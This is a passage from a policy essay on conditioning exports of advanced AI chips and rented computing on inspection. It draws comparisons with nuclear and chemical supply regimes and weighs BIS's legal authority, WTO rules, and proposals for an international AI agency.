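Suppose a government expects American chips to be worth $10 billion to its economy over five years, net of their price. Inspection would cost it $2 billion, mostly because inspectors might learn commercial or official secrets. If it refuses inspection, it can buy fewer and weaker chips elsewhere, worth a net $3 billion. It accepts, because the American chips are still worth $8 billion after the cost of inspection. It would accept much more intrusive inspection too, as long as the cost stayed below $7 billion.

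Suppose a rival offers slightly worse chips, worth $9 billion, and asks only for a list of serial numbers, which costs the buyer $0.5 billion. The rival's offer is worth a net $8.5 billion, so the buyer takes it. To win back the sale, the American supplier has to cut the buyer's inspection costs from $2 billion to less than $1.5 billion. China's reactor sales at Chashma put this kind of pressure on the nuclear rule, and the United States now cites such competition to defend its lighter terms for Saudi Arabia.

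Inspection costs more for a buyer with something to hide. If the government has a secret military project that it values at $6 billion and that inspection would end, *C* rises to $8 billion. The American offer is then worth only $2 billion, and the government prefers the $3 billion alternative even if the US has no serious rival. A full-scope condition will therefore tend to attract harmless buyers and put off the ones that worry the supplier most. The supplier still benefits when a buyer that refuses gets worse chips, but the supplier learns nothing about the secret project.

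Buyers also have to consider whether the supply will last. If the government sees a 30% chance of being cut off halfway through the five years, *V* falls from $10 billion to $8.5 billion. The order of June 2026, which cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models, gave buyers reason to worry. In November an analyst quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* said the new chip rule could give Washington a "fresh bargaining chip" as President Trump began a visit to China. A buyer will accept less inspection if it thinks Washington may trade away its supply, or tighten the terms, in talks with someone else.

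### Few chip makers, many data centres

The Nuclear Suppliers Group needs the agreement of 48 governments, while a chip agreement would need about five. Belfield suggests that a register of the best chips could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. American export law also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so Washington can restrict some sales without its partners' consent.

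The partners still have different commercial interests. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, an investor's commentary by Heffernan, reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. The company doesn't ship its most advanced lithography machines to China, but it still sells some older types there. The Dutch government would give up more trade by agreeing to stricter terms than the American government would by proposing them.

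The United States could also weaken its own position by selling chips to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s sold to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. It adds that Chinese companies could then build AI data centres around the world that compete with American ones. The substitution argument applies here too, since each H200 used in China could free a Huawei chip for export to a country that had refused American inspection. So far China has in effect blocked H200 imports to encourage use of domestic chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, though a large number are said to be in storage in Hong Kong.

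Computing power is much harder to control than chips, because dozens of countries have data centres that can rent it out. The same article quotes a Chinese consultant who thinks middlemen may be able to lease capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan for Chinese companies. If a suppliers' agreement covered only the chip-making countries, Kazakhstan could still rent to a company that had refused inspection, unless the agreement also attached conditions to the chips Kazakhstan buys.

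### What Huawei could sell

Huawei is the most likely rival. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on 6 November, estimates that the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. It may be Huawei's largest site in China, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch AI estimated the site's computing power from satellite images, using the size of the cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity the chips could draw.

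The main limit on Huawei's production is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of it as Huawei in 2028, and to get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. That would give Nvidia roughly 99 times Huawei's output of computing power. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

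These totals show that Huawei can't replace Nvidia for the whole world, but it might for one small country. Suppose a government wants the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 76% of the computing power of an H100, so the government would need about 13,000 of them. Xataka reports that 105,000 are already at Horinger, so Huawei could fill the order with about an eighth as many chips as it has put into that single site.

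China might not spare the chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented foreign capacity provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. The November rule is meant to cut off much of that rented capacity. Alibaba's chief executive has warned that its own shortage could get worse over the next two years. Every exported Ascend would add to the shortage at home, so Huawei would probably need political backing to sell abroad in quantity. China might provide it for a few friendly governments, as it did with reactors for Pakistan.

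Poor software also makes the Chinese offer less attractive. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for several years. But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some. A buyer that only wants to run a finished open model could manage with Chinese chips, but one that wants to train a leading model would find it much harder to do without Nvidia. The suppliers therefore have the most leverage over the training of leading models, which is their main concern.

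### What makes a condition legitimate?

Nuclear suppliers can point to a treaty that nearly every buyer has signed. Chemical suppliers can do the same with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The American chip rules are not based on any comparable treaty.

| | Nuclear supply | Chemical supply | American chip rules |
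|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the condition | Suppliers' guidelines, backed by a treaty | The treaty itself | American law |
| Who inspects | IAEA | OPCW | BIS, sellers and operators |
| Inspection of the main suppliers | Voluntary for nuclear-weapon states | Compulsory for all members | No international inspection |
| What buyers are promised | The "fullest possible" peaceful exchange | No undue limits on peaceful trade between members | No general promise |
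| Where a buyer can take a dispute | The IAEA's board, or arbitration on most questions | The OPCW's governing bodies | The Commerce Department |

#### Consent

Southeast Asian governments have mostly accepted the November rule. Malaysia agreed to comply before it had fully seen the terms. Its second finance minister said "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the trade ministry was still seeking clarification from Washington, and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had officially received the requirements.

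Singapore's answer was more guarded. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials check companies there, and said the government knew exactly how data centres in Singapore were using their chips. Singapore had already allowed American officials to visit the cloud company Megaspeed in June 2025. But it doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, though it promises to act against firms that use the country to evade them. Singapore has agreed to individual checks on particular companies, and a full-scope condition would require much more.

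Nobody has to buy American chips, the United States hasn't promised to supply them, and AI has no equivalent of the NPT's article on peaceful exchange. A buyer who accepts the terms has therefore arguably consented, but that consent means less if the supplier has deliberately made it harder to refuse. BIS's warning against using Huawei's Ascend chips does this by lowering *A*, the value of the buyer's alternative, without improving the American offer.

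This pressure has limits. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that, in its worst case, the restrictions would reduce Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That case assumes six months of disruption at data centres and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. The loss would be serious for data-centre companies but small for the country. A government might well accept such a loss rather than let foreign inspectors into its banks and ministries.

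#### Equal treatment

Suppose an American and a Malaysian operator have neighbouring data centres in Johor and order the same chips. The Malaysian company needs an American licence, while the American company's supplier only has to send reports. One adviser to AI companies told CNA that new projects with Chinese links should expect months of delay. Some difference is defensible, because American courts can punish the American parent, but the Malaysian operator needs a licence even if its record is excellent. Either company needs a licence if it supplies too much computing power to Chinese customers.

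The abandoned Diffusion Rule was unequal in another way. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* points out that the rule left Israel, Iceland and many EU members out of its most favoured group of 18 countries. An excluded country such as Poland could not have joined that group by accepting inspection. The nuclear rule also separates states, but a non-nuclear-weapon state can qualify by bringing a comprehensive safeguards agreement into force.

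#### Secrecy, inspectors and appeal

Nvidia will often be the supplier asking a data centre about its customers, and it has invested in cloud companies that may compete for those customers. BIS may also see the answers, and it is an agency of the United States, where those cloud companies are based. Information could still leak from an international agency, but the agency would have less to gain from a leak.

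Companies in supplier states also worry that inspections would expose their secrets. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Belfield suggests limiting data-centre inspections to the largest sites, where inspectors might check randomly chosen chips for tampering without looking at the work running on them. This would protect secrets, but it would fall far short of full-scope verification.

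A state that disagrees with the IAEA can go to the agency's board and can take most disputes about its safeguards agreement to arbitration. A company that BIS refuses can appeal to the head of BIS. The American export control law of 2018 rules out most ordinary court review and gives a foreign government no right of appeal. These limits on review would be more serious under a full-scope condition, because a mistaken finding about one building could cut off a whole country's supply.

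### Should AI suppliers accept inspection themselves?

The nuclear-weapon states faced this question while negotiating the NPT. West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would cost their industries money and expose their secrets, while American competitors would be exempt. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open all American nuclear activities to IAEA inspection except those with direct national security significance. The other four nuclear-weapon states later made their own offers.

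The IAEA inspects only a few of the plants that nuclear-weapon states offer for inspection. It would learn little from more visits, since these states may legally keep nuclear weapons and so have no need to divert fuel from power stations. The offers are mainly a gesture of fairness, though they also show other countries that a company can host inspectors and stay in business.

The United States also has an Additional Protocol, with a national security exclusion. The Commerce Department collects reports from American companies under it, and is taking public comments on the forms until 22 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026). BIS, which writes the chip rules, runs this programme and also helps companies host OPCW inspectors, so it already knows how to prepare American firms for international inspection.

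The argument for reciprocity is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear power. Nuclear safeguards are meant to stop new countries from getting the bomb, whereas companies in the main supplier country are building many of the most capable AI systems. Brazilians have as much reason to worry about an accident in a Californian laboratory as Americans have to worry about misuse in Brazil. If inspectors visited only the importing countries, they would miss much of the most dangerous work. They could cover most of it by focusing on the five to ten largest companies that Belfield would regulate.

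The main objection is that foreign inspectors could give spies another way to reach model weights. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Anyone who stole a leading model's weights could copy them at once, while a spy who learned the layout of a power station would still have to build one.

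Another objection is that inspection might slow the supplier while its rivals continue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be and found nobody had a clear answer. Without a clear answer, supporters of the argument can postpone restraint indefinitely. The objection also applies only to inspections that limit or delay research, which counting chips would not do.

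Suppliers could reasonably start by opening their own data centres to the counts they require of buyers, while keeping inspectors out of the laboratories until security improves. American-owned data centres abroad would be the easiest place to begin. The United States would have to reveal how much computing power its companies have there, but researchers already estimate much of that from satellite images. Opening the data centres would answer the complaint about unequal burdens, but other countries still couldn't tell from the counts whether American companies are training dangerous models. For that, they would need access to the laboratories or independent tests of the models.

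### May BIS regulate rented computing?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of items within a foreign country. A company that rents out computing power doesn't send its customer a chip, software or technology. WilmerHale notes that BIS gave this as the reason for its old advice on cloud services.

BIS then supported a bill to change the law, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would authorise BIS to regulate remote access as well as exports and transfers, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). BIS issued its rule in mid-November without waiting for the bill to become law, and the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

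A court could not infer from the unfinished bill alone that BIS lacks the power, since legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has. But it is awkward for BIS to claim a power it had asked Congress to provide. It is also awkward that in October 2023, the month of the rule it now relies on, BIS said it was "concerned" about Chinese use of rented computing and was still considering a regulatory response. Mondaq takes this to mean that the rules at the time did not cover renting.

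BIS presents its new rule as a logical extension of existing chip controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The argument is fairly convincing for new shipments, because export agencies have long refused to license goods for a forbidden use and the seller does hand over the chips. It is less convincing when a data centre in Norway already owns its chips and signs up a Chinese customer. BIS treats that as a transfer because the regulations define a transfer to include a change of end use or end user. Opponents can answer that the data centre is still the user of the chips and the customer receives only a service.

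A company that wanted to test this in court would have to argue that BIS had exceeded its legal authority, or break the rule and defend itself against a penalty. Few companies that depend on American chips will want to try. An act of Congress would settle the American dispute, but it would not resolve the complaint that other countries had no say.

#### The security exception in trade law

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to restrict exports through licences, with some exceptions, and not to favour one member over another in most circumstances. But Article XXI of the main treaty on trade in goods lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must concern nuclear material, arms and other supplies for a military establishment, or a war or other emergency in international relations. A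 separate treaty on services, which could apply to rented computing, has a similar exception.

Nuclear fuel fits the exception easily because the treaty mentions it by name. AI chips aren't named, so the United States would have to argue that the chip trade supplies a foreign military, at least indirectly, or that relations with China amount to an emergency. The United States maintains that each country can decide for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a case about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods. The panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed and whether the measures were plausibly connected to it.

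By that standard, the United States could probably defend a ban on sales to the Chinese military. A licence requirement for Brazil is harder to justify, because the United States has no comparable conflict with Brazil and the case rests on the risk of diversion. The terms for H200s would be even harder to justify, since the cap on sales to China looks more like protection for American customers than a security measure.

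China brought a WTO complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022. Even a ruling would have had little immediate effect, because the losing side can leave a dispute unresolved by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which has not had enough members to hear cases since December 2019. In practice, trade law gives recipients an argument to use in negotiations but no quick way to recover their supply.

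### Could a treaty contain the supply condition?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, avoids much of the nuclear dispute because its members wrote the limits on supply into the text. They sorted chemicals into three lists according to danger and commercial use:

- Members may transfer the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents, only to other members, in small amounts, and for a few purposes such as medical research.
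- Since 2000 members have not been allowed to trade the second group with non-members. It includes thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and which can also be made into mustard gas.
- Members may sell the third group, such as phosgene for plastics, to a non-member if its government certifies the use and the users and promises not to pass the chemicals on.

An AI treaty could copy this arrangement. Members might sell the newest chips only to each other, and sell older ones to outsiders in return for a government certificate. Every member would know the terms before joining, and no supplier could waive them for a favoured customer without breaking the treaty, whereas the nuclear suppliers were able to exempt India by changing their own policy.

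Every member must also accept inspections. American and German chemical plants are open to the OPCW on the same terms as Indian ones. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any suspect site in another member's territory, though none did so in the convention's first 25 years. This equality has limits, because American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

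The convention has not ended arguments about supply. Some members also belong to the Australia Group, an informal group that agrees on export controls for chemical and biological goods. Developing countries complain that these controls restrict trade with states that have already accepted the treaty, much as they complain about the Nuclear Suppliers Group. An AI treaty would need to state whether suppliers could add their own conditions, or the same argument would start again.

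A bigger obstacle is that governments have not agreed on what an AI treaty should ban, for themselves or for anyone else, and inspectors can't look for forbidden AI training until someone has defined it. The chemical convention avoids this problem because it bans a class of weapons for every member, so inspectors can look for nerve gas in any country.

### Proposals for AI institutions

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, check compliance and share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear power. It would start with cooperation between national AI safety institutes, then add remote monitoring and finally data-centre inspections. The Secure Chips Agreement would put pressure on states to join, and a state that lost access to chips could regain it by correcting the problem.

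This proposal is the closest to the nuclear condition. It improves on the current American rules in that a state outside the agreement could qualify by accepting inspection, whereas a Chinese company today has no general way to earn access to the best American chips. But Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely, because of hostility between the United States and China and fear of espionage. An agency made up of American allies would look to outsiders much like a suppliers' group with inspectors.

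Critics say that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but still disagree about AI. Belfield answers that independent tests of new models will provide the evidence. Tests can show that a model helps people design weapons, but they are less useful for deciding how much risk a country should accept for faster growth.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different kind of body in 2023, modelled on the organisations that oversee civil aviation and shipping. It would certify whether a country regulates AI companies properly, and would leave most checks on companies to that country. Governments would find this less intrusive, and it could cover domestic chips as well as imported ones. But the certificate would only be as reliable as the national regulator, so it would be a poor safeguard against a secret project run by the government itself.

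Two other proposals differ mainly in whom they would restrict. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want states to track chips to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. They expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. This plan needs less trust between China and the United States because both want to keep AI weapons from terrorists, but it covers only chip tracking, not verification of a whole state. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would build controls that could halt training above a set limit everywhere, including in the supplier states. Their plan is the fairest to recipients, but it would require the United States and China to give up the most.

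A suppliers' group could be set up soonest, because it needs only a few governments to agree on common terms and need not wait for a treaty or an agency. The nuclear group began this way too, but by then the IAEA had existed for 18 years and the NPT had been in force for five. An AI group would have to recruit its own inspectors and persuade buyers to admit them, with no earlier promise from the buyers to cite. Existing treaty meetings are unlikely to help. According to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026), the 2026 NPT Review Conference did not address even the links between AI and nuclear weapons.

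Recipients would have good reason to ask for guaranteed supply in return for inspection. Belfield expects large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent limits on their access. A supplier could reduce that resentment by promising a fixed quantity of chips for several years, with independent review before any cut-off. In the earlier example, a firm guarantee would restore *V* from $8.5 billion to $10 billion, so the supplier could ask the recipient to accept $1.5 billion more in inspection costs. The supplier would have to give up the freedom to use chips as leverage in unrelated disputes, and the United States has shown little sign of wanting to do that.

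China has objected to this approach. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed both exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development and technological monopolies that disrupt the supply of AI goods. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, which it presented as a way to share AI more widely. This offer appeals to countries that resent American conditions, but China has not proposed to open its own data centres to inspectors.

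A supply condition would give suppliers little leverage over China. Its regulators have told new data-centre projects with state funding to use only domestic chips, according to a Reuters report that Heffernan cites. American-designed chips will still provide about 65% of China's AI computing power in 2027, according to an Institute for Progress forecast reported by ServerNews, a Russian technology site. But a government that turns away H200s when it is short of chips is unlikely to accept inspection of its whole AI industry to get more of them. It would be more likely to consider inspection under an agreement that also let inspectors into American data centres.
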